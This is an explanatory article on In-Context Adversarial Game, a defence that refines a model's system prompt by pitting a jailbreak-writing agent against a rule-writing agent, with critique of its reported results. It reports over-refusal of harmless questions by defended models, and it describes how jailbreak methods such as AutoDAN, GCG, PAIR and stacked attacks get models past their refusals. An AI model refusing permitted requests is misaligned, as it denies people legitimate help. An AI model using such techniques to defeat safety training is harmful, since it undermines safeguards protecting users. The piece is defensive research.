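# In-Context Adversarial Game (ICAG): defending language models against jailbreaks by rewriting the system prompt

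## Jailbreaks and defences written into the prompt

In-Context Adversarial Game (ICAG) is a method for defending large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. Zhou, Han and colleagues introduced ICAG in February 2024 in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* and presented it later that year at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Without changing the model itself, the method produces a set of safety rules to add to the system prompt, the instructions that whoever deploys a model places before the user's message.

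ICAG combines two older ideas. Several groups reported in 2023 that adding a few sentences of safety instructions to the prompt makes many jailbreaks fail. Researchers in image recognition had for years attacked their own models during training to make them more robust.

### Why jailbreaks work

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. Their attacker can only use a chat window, and cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or edit the system prompt. Zhou and colleagues use a simpler setup, in which the attacker adds a separate piece of text, the jailbreak prompt, to a harmful question. The usual measure is the jailbreak success rate, the share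 of attempts that a judge marks as producing harmful answers. The judge may be a person, a small classifier or another language model, which is one reason rates from different papers may not be comparable.

A model that refuses a plain request may answer the same request when it is disguised. Zhou and colleagues adopt the explanation that the model has competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak sets up a request where refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very improbable continuation.

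Wei and colleagues tested this with attacks that isolate the conflict. One attack tells the model to begin its answer with an innocuous opening. The model complies because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. Another attack forbids the usual wording of refusals. As controls, they replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden content. When they reversed the wording restrictions, the second attack produced no forbidden behaviour on any prompt in the dataset. So the particular conflict mattered, not just the length or strangeness of the input.

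They also proposed a second cause, mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand an encoded or oddly formatted request without having learned to refuse it. In their tests of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, attacks that exploited these two causes succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, and on all 32 prompts adapted from the developers' own safety testing. They doubted that scale would help, because the conflict comes from the training objective and a larger model has more abilities that safety training may not cover.

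This is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the specific reasons for these failures are still insufficiently understood. The failures also occur in models newer than those of 2023. In experiments by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B, with no added defence, complied with under 4% of plainly harmful requests. But nine jailbreak methods, run on a different set of requests, succeeded 34% of the time on average against an undefended agent, and the strongest succeeded 76% of the time.

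Some jailbreak prompts are written by hand. Others are assembled by search programs that test which strings make a harmful answer more probable, or produced by language models that rewrite failed attempts until one works. Search tends to produce gibberish, while the other two methods produce readable prose, and this difference determines which defences can work.

### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene in training, at the input, in the prompt, or at the output. Mia and colleagues also include the model's internal state during generation, and they classify prompt defences as input filtering and transformation. Training changes the model's own dispositions but requires access to the weights.

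Input filters need no such access, and they work well against gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The filter caught essentially every attack string that their search program had built, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary requests, too many for a service that would simply drop them. Fluent jailbreaks pass through such a filter. Jain and colleagues also had a second model paraphrase each request first, which cut the attack success rate on the open model Vicuna-7B from 79% to 5% but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly a tenth.

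Output filters inspect the answer before the user sees it. They can catch harmful content regardless of how the attacker obtained it, but a model that can use tools may already have sent an email or changed a file by then. Repeated checking at any stage also takes time. In tests by Mia and colleagues, one defence that perturbs the input many times raised response times from about 72 seconds to 825.

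Developers now tend to layer these measures, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. A prompt defence is a convenient layer. It can be used with closed models, because anyone who can send text to a model can add text in front of the user's message. It adds some tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to each request but requires no training. A deployer can also use the same text with a different model, but would need to measure how well it works there.

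The drawback of a prompt defence follows from the account of competing objectives. The defence relies on the model's readiness to follow instructions, which many jailbreaks also exploit. It adds one more competing instruction, which the model may not follow.

### Three prompt defences from 2023

Zhou and colleagues compare ICAG with three earlier defences of this type, all from late 2023 and first tested on models of that period.

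Self-Reminder is the simplest of these defences. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put the user's message between two short reminders that the model should behave responsibly and produce nothing harmful or misleading. They took the idea from the psychological technique of setting oneself cues to keep to an intended behaviour. A reminder before the message worked better than one after it, and using both worked best. The defence cut the jailbreak success rate on ChatGPT from about 67% to 19%, but helped much less on Vicuna, whose makers had not emphasised safety in training. Xie and colleagues concluded that reminders work only on models that have already learned to behave responsibly.

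Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* that reminding a model that safety matters does not establish how much it matters relative to helpfulness. Their prompt tells the model to put safety above helpfulness and gives two worked examples, one of a harmless question with a helpful answer and one of a harmful question with a refusal. The model must also write a short passage of "internal thoughts" on whether complying would violate this priority before it writes its final response. The deployer can hide these thoughts from the user. Of the three defences, Goal Prioritization applies the theory of competing objectives most literally, since it tries to resolve the conflict by specifying in advance which objective takes priority.

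Goal Prioritization also has a fine-tuned version, in which a finished model is trained further on harmful requests under both orderings, safety first and helpfulness first. This teaches it to follow the stated priority instead of refusing everything. Zhou and colleagues used only the prompt version, which makes the comparison fair because neither it nor ICAG changes the model's weights.

In-Context Defense relies on imitation rather than explicit argument. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, an ability known as in-context learning. Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, paired harmful requests with refusals and placed the pairs ahead of the user's message. The model then tends to continue the pattern. The same paper shows that examples can also make a model more likely to comply.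 With five examples of compliance in place of the refusals, Vicuna-7B went from answering none of 100 harmful requests to answering 44.

These defences date from a time when undefended models were much weaker at refusing harmful requests. Mia and colleagues compared sixteen defences, including Self-Reminder and In-Context Defense, on two newer models. For both models, using no defence ranked in the top three overall on a score combining safety, usefulness and cost.

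Zhou and colleagues object instead that safety instructions of this sort come from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and so cover new ones poorly. This is slightly unfair to Self-Reminder, because Xie and colleagues also built an automatic procedure in which GPT-4 repeatedly revised the reminder using results on 370 training prompts. But those jailbreak prompts stayed the same while GPT-4 revised the reminder.

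### Adversarial training, and why not simply use it

Adversarial training supplies the missing opponent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form while working on image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool. They wrote the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

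Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most a small amount. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the defender adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small on average over the data.

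In practice, the attacker and defender take turns. The attacker follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, for a handful of steps, keeping its changes within S. The defender then trains on the altered images, and the attacker starts again on the updated model. If the worst-case loss becomes small, no permitted change can fool the classifier. This guarantee covers only changes within S, and even there the defence succeeded only partly. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the best model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacker.

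In theory, the scheme also works for language models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker searches for the jailbreak prompt that makes a given harmful answer most probable. The defender changes the model's weights to make a refusal probable and the harmful answer improbable, while a second term in the objective preserves performance on ordinary requests.

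Zhou and colleagues give three reasons for not applying adversarial training directly to language models. The first is that retraining a large model takes a great deal of computation, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model. Generating the attacks also takes a lot of computation. Pixels vary continuously, so a gradient step on an image yields another image, but words are discrete, so a gradient step on text doesn't generally yield other words. Jain and colleagues noted that strong adversarial training on images needs fewer than ten gradient steps per training step, whereas the text attacks of 2023 needed thousands of model evaluations, and a single attack string could take hours on several processors.

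Their second reason is a shortage of good attacks to train on. Jain and colleagues had the same problem. Fresh attack strings were impractical to produce, so they mixed human-written harmful prompts into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but when an attack string was attached, it fell only from 96% to 95%. A harsher variant, which also trained the model away from harmful sample answers, made the model repeat the same token over and over.

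The third reason is that the robustness gained from adversarial training does not transfer, because it is stored in one model's weights. The whole procedure must be repeated for the next model.

These reasons matter most to people who don't own the model. A passage that Willison (2023) posted in March 2023 describes researchers already using adversarial training on ChatGPT, with one chatbot attacking another and the successful attacks going into the training data. The objection about computation has also weakened since 2024. Continuous adversarial training moves the attacker's search from words to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens, where gradient steps work again. Fu and Wang count adversarial training among the most effective jailbreak defences and report that the continuous kind protects against both search-built and readable attacks. Zhang, Birrell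 and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, refine it by giving harder attack examples more weight. Continuous training also partly answers the second reason, since the defender no longer needs a stock of finished jailbreak prompts. But all of these methods require access to the weights, so only the owner of a closed model can use them on it, and each new model still needs its own training.

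An attacker and a defender can also compete while the model's weights θ stay fixed, with the defender changing only the text in front of the user's message. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, optimising a defensive prefix through adversarial tuning. In ICAG, Zhou and colleagues wanted both sides to work in ordinary language, with one model improving jailbreak prompts and another turning the successful ones into safety rules. They asked whether a contest played only in the prompt could still produce a defence that works against unfamiliar attacks and transfers between models.

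## How the attack and defence agents produce a system prompt

Besides the attack model and the assistant model that writes the rules, ICAG uses a protected model, which receives the rules as its system prompt, and a judge model, which decides whether each answer is harmful. Zhou and colleagues ran the method separately for four protected models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the default attack model and assistant model, so in one run it filled both of those roles and was also the protected model. Llama 3 8B was the judge during the game, and the stronger GPT-4o replaced it for the final tests.

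The game starts from 80 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online. They come from a set of 155 that Xie and colleagues used for Self-Reminder, and Zhou and colleagues kept the other 75 for testing. All 80 are attached to the same harmful question. This reduces the computation the game needs, but any variety has to come from the jailbreak prompts.

### The attack agent

At the start of a round, the protected model answers all the combined prompts under its current system prompt, and the judge sorts them into successes and failures. The failures go to the attack agent, which is the attack model plus a program that stores earlier results and feeds them back to the attack model.

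For each failed prompt, the program finds the five most similar successful ones and picks one at random. The attack model compares the two, works out why only one succeeded, and records the reason as a general rule in a shared pool. It then rewrites the failed prompt using a rule from the pool, with the successful prompt as a reference. If the protected model still refuses, the attack model may try again, up to three times in all. Separately, AutoDAN, an automatic search method that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, produces more jailbreaks for six harmful questions on different topics.

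The attack agent always learns from a successful example. Zhou and colleagues argue that a chat model may not know ways of getting past safeguards, so asking it to reflect on a failure alone would achieve little. But the attacker then depends on earlier successes, so the better the protected model is at refusing, the weaker the attacker ICAG can build. Few prompts succeeded against GPT-3.5 during the game, and Zhou and colleagues say this is why the attacks developed there were weak. In an earlier version of the paper, they had to stop the game against Llama 2 after one round because no jailbreak prompt succeeded any more.

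### The defence agent

The defence agent works only on prompts that succeeded, including the new ones. For each, the assistant model writes a similar but milder prompt that the protected model would refuse, presumably because the weaker disguise makes the request easier to recognise.

In the next step, called reflection, the assistant reads both prompts and any defence strategies that have already failed, and looks for the difference that let one prompt through. It then writes one new strategy as an instruction for the system prompt. The assistant's instructions require that the strategy not block harmless questions, and give the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

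The program tests the strategy, a short instruction, by placing it before the original jailbreak prompt and sending both to the protected model. If the judge still rates the answer harmful, the assistant reflects again, up to three times. A prompt that still works after all three attempts adds no rule in that round, but it stays in the pool, so a later round may deal with it.

The assistant then merges the successful strategies into the rule list. It reads several strategies beside the existing rules and chooses one operation:

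- **Add** a rule if the strategies contain something very different from the existing ones.
- **Edit** a rule to make it more general, while keeping everything it already covered.
- **Remove** a rule that duplicates another or conflicts with the strategies.
- **Agree** with a rule that already covers the strategies, which leaves the list unchanged.

The updated list becomes the system prompt for the next round.

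This process would reward a defence that refused everything. To counter that, Zhou and colleagues include 50 harmless questions from XSTest, a set of 250 prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. When the protected model refuses one, the assistant reflects on the refusal and tries to write an instruction that prevents it. They keep the other 200 questions for testing.

### One round in numbers

The counts in this example are invented, and "request X" stands for the harmful question. Suppose the protected model starts without rules. It answers request X when it comes with any of 30 of the 80 jailbreak prompts, and refuses with the other 50. The attack agent rewrites those 50, and 12 of them succeed. AutoDAN adds 6 more, which gives the defence agent 48 successful prompts.

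One of the 48 prompts surrounds request X with a long list of unrelated instructions. The assistant writes a version with fewer of these instructions, which the model refuses. The assistant then compares the two prompts and proposes a sentence telling the model to check for instructions unrelated to the question. The model refuses request X when this sentence is added before the original prompt, so the strategy moves on to the next step.

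Suppose the assistant finds a working strategy for 36 of the 48 prompts and fails in all three attempts on the other 12. The model also refuses 15 of the 50 harmless questions, and reflection fixes 9 of these, which brings the total to 45 strategies. If the assistant reads them five at a time, it performs nine operations, say five additions, two edits, one removal and one agreement, which leaves four rules in the system prompt. In round two, the model receives the 48 successful prompts with those rules in place.

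### What the game approximates

Zhou and colleagues describe a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but they don't write its objective as a formula. The following is a gloss on their description, modelled on the formula for adversarial training:

$$\min_{s}\left[\;\max_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[J(q, M_s(q+p))\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[R(M_s(b))\big]\;\right]$$

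Here s is the system prompt and M_s is the protected model using it. The attacker attaches a jailbreak prompt p, from the set P of all possible jailbreak prompts, to a harmful question q. J is 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. In the second term, b is a harmless request, R is 1 if the model refuses it, and λ is the weight given to a wrongful refusal.

ICAG only approximates this. The inner maximum ranges over every possible jailbreak prompt, whereas the game uses a finite pool that starts with 80. The attack agent also collects whatever succeeds within three tries, rather than looking for the most effective prompt.

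The defender's search is just as rough. ICAG's assistant guesses a sentence and the program checks whether it works, so there is no gradient to follow, although the assistant's instructions call each strategy a "gradient" by analogy. Each check covers only one strategy and one prompt. Zhou and colleagues describe no step that tests the merged list before adopting it, or restores the old list if the new one does worse. In practice, λ has no set value, so the balance between safety and usefulness depends on how the assistant words the rules.

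Zhou and colleagues report that the game converges, usually within ten rounds. In game theory, the natural end point would be a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Their evidence is a validation curve that flattens. After each round, they combined the 80 starting prompts with three harmful questions and measured the jailbreak success rate. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the attack agent can still find new prompts that work. For Vicuna, it levelled off with more than 40% of attempts still succeeding, so further rounds were no longer reducing the success rate of the starting prompts, but the attack agent still had many successful prompts to work from.

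### The printed system prompts

The paper prints one finished system prompt for each of the four models. Each prompt first tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, then lists the rules, and ends by telling it to answer legitimate queries and politely refuse harmful ones. The table also gives the length of each ICAG-5 prompt (the system prompt after five rounds) and the time each model took to answer 100 ordinary test questions with and without it.

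| Protected model | Rules in the printed prompt | Length of ICAG-5 prompt (tokens) | Seconds without ICAG-5 | Seconds with ICAG-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 193 | 397 | 408 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 439 | 184 | 291 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 224 | 198 | 243 |
| Vicuna 7B | 22 | 468 | 244 | 397 |

The two models that were easiest to jailbreak got the longest lists of instructions. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak defences lead to stronger attacks and so to more complex rules, which these models find harder to follow.

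The assistant's instructions forbid adding a rule when the list already has more than ten, so lists of 18 and 22 rules should not have been possible. Either GPT-3.5 exceeded the limit or the program merged the rules in some other way, and the paper doesn't explain which. The instructions to avoid duplicates didn't work well either, as four of Mistral's rules call for keyword filters or scans.

Many of the rules also require things a language model can't do. Mistral's list includes instructions to "implement multi-factor authentication methods" and run real-time monitoring. Vicuna's calls for a system that tracks how fast a user consumes tokens, and GPT-3.5's calls for sending suspicious prompts to human reviewers, though the experiment has none. The rules read like advice to a software team, probably because the reflection template requires every strategy to start with the word "Implement".

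Such rules can remain because the retest checks only whether the model refuses. A sentence about authentication may pass simply by making the model more cautious. Other rules are more relevant, such as one telling GPT-3.5 to look for out-of-context instructions. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the rules one by one, and none of their ablations (tests with a component removed or replaced) uses the frame without any rules, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the rules and how much from the plain instruction to refuse harmful requests.

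The harmless questions also visibly affected the prompts. Vicuna's list explicitly allows requests about pet care, bereavement and careers. Llama 3's first rule is to ask users to confirm their intent before sensitive actions, but it exempts jokes, fictional characters and "any input that deviates from the predefined format or template". Read literally, this exempts fictional framing and strange formatting, which are both common ways to disguise jailbreaks. The loophole may have mattered little for Llama 3, which resisted nearly all the attacks without any defence, but it could matter more if a deployer gave the same prompt to another model.

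Producing a system prompt is cheap. Each round took one to two hours on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, so five rounds would take five to ten hours. Zhou and colleagues put the fees for calling commercial models during the game at under three dollars for GPT-3.5 and under two dollars for each of the others. Testing cost far more, about 200 dollars, mainly because GPT-4o judged the answers. The defence also increased response times, by 3% for GPT-3.5 and 63% for Vicuna.

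### Contests that change the weights

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an attacker and a defender compete by training both, starting from the same 65-billion-parameter model. In each round, the attacker writes new prompts modelled on its earlier successes, and automatic scorers rate the defender's answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that draw unsafe answers become training data for the attacker, and safe, helpful answers become training data for the defender. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7%.

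Ge and colleagues select their attacker's training data by what works against the current target, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the difference when they object that this attacker merely imitates old successes and ignores feedback from the defender. The attacker does lack ICAG's explicit comparison between failures and successes. Ge and colleagues also used a safety prompt, but only in the first round, to generate safer answers for the target to train on. They then dropped it because it brought no further gain and risked making the improved model too cautious.

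*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights using a score for each outcome. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores by getting the defender to refuse one of these. The attacker therefore tries to cause over-refusal by making harmless requests look suspicious, whereas ICAG uses the same 50 harmless questions throughout and has no attacker trying to disguise them as harmful.

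Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt is safe, as measured by the scoring model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and that unsafe answers score below zero, so a defender that gave an unsafe answer could do better by refusing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for attack and defence, arguing that opposing goals pull a single set of weights in conflicting directions. They freeze one model while training the other, then switch. They also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, and concluded that the game had gradually settled into an equilibrium. This test is more informative than ICAG's validation curve because it tracks the attacker as well. However,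 their trained 7-billion-parameter defender remained vulnerable to an attack it had not trained against. A newer version of AutoDAN succeeded against it 55% of the time, down from 75% before training.

These experiments also give mixed evidence on whether the attacker needs to keep learning. Liu and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of attacks and another through self-play. On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the first gave harmful answers 51% of the time and the second 37%. Wen and colleagues compared their full method with a version whose attacker still wrote new prompts but no longer learned. With the frozen attacker, the defender gave fewer harmful answers on the same benchmark (13% against 20%), but it also complied with fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest (81% against 95%).

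Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *ACEA* that Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, like adversarial training, cannot include a model whose weights are unavailable. ICAG can. To test whether ICAG's attack agent was useful, Zhou and colleagues compared ICAG with ICAG-0, a system prompt that the defence agent derives from the 80 starting prompts without the attack agent.

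## What the experiments show about success, over-refusal and transfer

Zhou and colleagues compared ICAG with ICAG-0, with no defence, and with Self-Reminder, Goal Prioritization and In-Context Defense. They ran each defence on all four protected models against ten attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Five of the attacks start from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions that a model should refuse. They are AutoDAN; GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of gibberish; PAIR, which has a language model rewrite failed attempts; the In-Context Attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance; and Combination 2, from *Jailbroken*, which stacks several techniques.

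The other five attacks pair each of the 75 test prompts from the Self-Reminder data with five harmful questions, for 375 attempts per attack. One attack uses the prompts as people posted them. Three others each add one method to the prompts: GCG, the In-Context Attack or Combination 2. The fifth uses ICAG's own attack agent to rewrite the prompts.

Zhou and colleagues say they tested on 510 AdvBench instructions, leaving out ten they had used for training or validation. But their percentages fit a total of 520. For example, 1.73% is 9 out of 520, and no whole number out of 510 gives that figure. So the ten instructions probably stayed in the test, where they could shift a rate by about two points at most. PAIR's rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests they ran it on only 50 instructions.

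### Average success rates

The table gives the jailbreak success rate in percent, averaged over the ten attacks.

| Protected model | No defence | Best older defence | ICAG-0 | ICAG-5 | ICAG-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.68 | 19.36 (Goal Prioritization) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.55 | 64.54 (Self-Reminder) | 57.32 | 55.96 | 58.45 |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.48 | 55.16 (Self-Reminder) | 55.67 | 51.81 | 50.64 |
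| Llama 3 8B | 1.54 | 0 (In-Context Defense) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

ICAG stopped nearly all jailbreak attempts on GPT-3.5, but more than half still succeeded on Mistral and Vicuna. Under ICAG-5, even the posted jailbreak prompts, with nothing added, worked 62% of the time on Mistral and 46% on Vicuna.

The headline claim is that ICAG lowers the jailbreak success rate by an average of 7.99 percentage points compared with the best older defence. This figure matches the table if we use ICAG's best result for each model, which comes after ten rounds for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna but five for Mistral. Choosing the number of rounds after seeing the test results slightly overstates the gain. With five rounds for every model, the gain is 7.63 points, and with ten it is 7.36.

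A bigger problem is that the gain is uneven across models. GPT-3.5 contributes 18.88 points, Mistral 8.58 and Vicuna 4.52, while Llama 3 shows a tiny loss. GPT-3.5 accounts for 59% of the total, and most of its share comes from one attack, Combination 2. On GPT-3.5, that attack succeeded 90% of the time on AdvBench and 70% on the Self-Reminder data under Goal Prioritization, compared with 2% and 4% under ICAG-5. The other eight attacks had an average success rate of 4.3% under Goal Prioritization and 0.2% under ICAG-5. ICAG did fix a major weakness in GPT-3.5, but the weaker models remained vulnerable to Combination 2, which still succeeded on 77% of AdvBench instructions with Mistral and 83% with Vicuna.

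Adding an output filter helped those models more. Zhou and colleagues combined ICAG-5 with PARDEN, a filter that has the model repeat its own answer, and tested the pair on the ten attacks plus two others. The average attack success rate fell from 48% with ICAG-5 alone to 21% on Mistral, and from 44% to 24% on Vicuna. PARDEN with its original system prompt had rates of 44% and 38%, slightly lower than ICAG-5 alone. The paper doesn't report how often the combination refuses harmless questions.

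All of these rates depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran AutoDAN on undefended Vicuna-7B with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the answers in three ways. The success rate was 100% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 4% with a trained classifier, and 64% with a language model applying written criteria. The last figure is close to the 68% that Zhou and colleagues found with GPT-4o. For GCG, the success rate was 34% with the same kind of language-model judge, compared with 62% in Zhou and colleagues' results, though the attack settings also differed.

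Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2, and none succeeded with one answer per request. When they sampled 100 answers per request at an ordinary sampling setting, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. GPT-3.5's near-zero attack success rates under ICAG might also rise if an attacker could keep asking.

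### How unfamiliar the attacks were

Zhou and colleagues call all ten test attacks "unseen", which describes the prompts better than the methods. The game had already used AutoDAN, the Self-Reminder test prompts come from the same collection as the starting prompts, and one test attack is the game's own rewriting procedure.

That leaves four AdvBench attacks whose methods the game didn't use to generate jailbreak prompts: GCG, PAIR, the In-Context Attack and Combination 2. On these, ICAG-5 averages 0.4% on GPT-3.5, 28% on Mistral and 34% on Vicuna, compared with 24%, 40% and 42% for the best older defence. ICAG's lead is larger here than over all ten attacks, so familiarity with the test methods doesn't explain its advantage.

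Practice on AutoDAN didn't reliably help against AutoDAN either. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 36% of the time under ICAG-5 and 21% under ICAG-10, but only 10% under Self-Reminder, which involves no such practice.

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues test the defences against two attacks not used in the game. DrAttack breaks a request into pieces for the model to reassemble, and MultiJail asks harmful questions in several languages. ICAG-5 cut DrAttack's success rate from 83% to zero on GPT-3.5, from 47% to 8% on Mistral and from 35% to 10% on Vicuna. Goal Prioritization also reached zero on GPT-3.5, and Self-Reminder came close to ICAG-5 on Vicuna, at 12%. MultiJail succeeded less than 8% of the time even without a defence, so it is a poor test for comparing the defences.

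### What the attack rounds add

ICAG-0 achieves most of the improvement. Using it instead of the best round for every model would reduce the headline gain from 7.99 points to 6.30. On GPT-3.5, ten rounds lower the success rate by less than half a point. On Mistral, five rounds lower it by 1.4 points and ten rounds raise it by 1.1.

The game's results are strongest on Vicuna. ICAG-0 is slightly worse than Self-Reminder, but after five rounds ICAG is 3.4 points better than Self-Reminder. By round ten, better defence against AutoDAN and GCG accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over ICAG-0. The attack agent had used AutoDAN in the game but not GCG, so some of the benefit transfers to a different kind of attack.

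These are single runs, but Zhou and colleagues also ran the whole procedure three times with different kinds of harmful question and averaged the results over twelve attacks, the original ten plus DrAttack and MultiJail. On Vicuna, the average attack success rate was 47.4% with the best older defence and 45.2% with ICAG-0, so ICAG-0 was already ahead without the attack agent. ICAG-5 lowered the rate to 43.6%, a further 1.6 points, which is about the size of ICAG-0's standard deviation across the three runs (1.5 points). On Mistral, the gain after ten rounds was 1.2 points. The game may have a small real benefit, but three runs are too few to establish it.

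The ablations give a better idea of which parts of the method matter. Each ICAG-5 variant in the table changes one part, and the figures are again average success rates over the ten attacks.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 23.09 | 64.54 | 55.16 |
| ICAG-0 | 0.86 | 57.32 | 55.67 |
| ICAG-5 | 0.73 | 55.96 | 51.81 |
| ICAG-5 with Self-Reminder's template | 20.21 | 64.26 | 58.60 |
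| ICAG-5 without the milder comparison prompt | 0.46 | 60.40 | 54.70 |
| ICAG-5 with a plain summary instead of rule merging | 0.83 | 61.98 | 51.07 |
| ICAG-5 with Llama 3 as attack model | 2.75 | 56.78 | 57.11 |
| ICAG-5 with Llama 3 as assistant model | 2.11 | 63.67 | 56.49 |

Replacing ICAG's templates for reflection and rule-writing with the one from Self-Reminder changes the results most. This variant still has an attack agent and five rounds, but it does only about as well as Self-Reminder on GPT-3.5 and Mistral, and worse on Vicuna. The weaker result on GPT-3.5 comes almost entirely from Combination 2, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on AdvBench. The instructions given to the assistant model therefore matter far more than the contest with an attacker.

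Other parts of the method help less consistently. Comparing each jailbreak prompt with a milder version helps on Mistral and Vicuna but not on GPT-3.5. Merging the rules with the four operations helps only on Mistral, and on Vicuna a plain summary does slightly better. With Llama 3 as the attack model, Vicuna ends up less protected than under ICAG-0, which has no attack agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's weaker reasoning, but that would explain a smaller benefit from the game, not a worse result than ICAG-0. Variation between runs could account for the difference.

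### Different questions and an earlier version

To check the Self-Reminder data, Zhou and colleagues repeated those five attacks with five other harmful questions. They describe the results as consistent with the first set, which is true for ICAG. ICAG-5's average on GPT-3.5 was 1.1% with the first five questions and 1.2% with the second five.

The average attack success rate against Self-Reminder on the same model fell from 22% to 3.4%. About three-quarters of the drop came from Combination 2, which fell from 83% to 12%, although it still succeeded 82% of the time without a defence. Most of the rest came from GCG, which fell from 15% to 2%. ICAG-5's lead over the best older defence on these attacks shrank from 16 points to about 2. Five questions are evidently too few for a stable comparison. The AdvBench result, in which Combination 2 succeeded against Self-Reminder 90% of the time, deserves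 more weight because it covers about 520 instructions.

An earlier version of the paper reports a much smaller gap between ICAG and Self-Reminder. It tested five attacks, all on the Self-Reminder data. On GPT-3.5, the attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time on average under ICAG and 7.1% under Self-Reminder. On Mistral, the two defenses were within half a point of each other, at about 42% and 43%. ICAG had a clear lead only on Vicuna, where the average was 40%, compared with 45% under Self-Reminder.

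For the final version, Zhou and colleagues changed the judge, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3, and added the AutoDAN and Combination 2 attacks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, ICAG's large advantage on GPT-3.5 appeared only after they added Combination 2.

### Over-refusal and general ability

Zhou and colleagues measured over-refusal with the 200 XSTest questions they had kept out of the game. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

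| Protected model | No defence | Goal Prioritization | Self-Reminder | In-Context Defense | ICAG-0 | ICAG-5 | ICAG-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.5 | 54.0 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 55.5 | 47.5 | 51.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 37.0 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 44.0 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |

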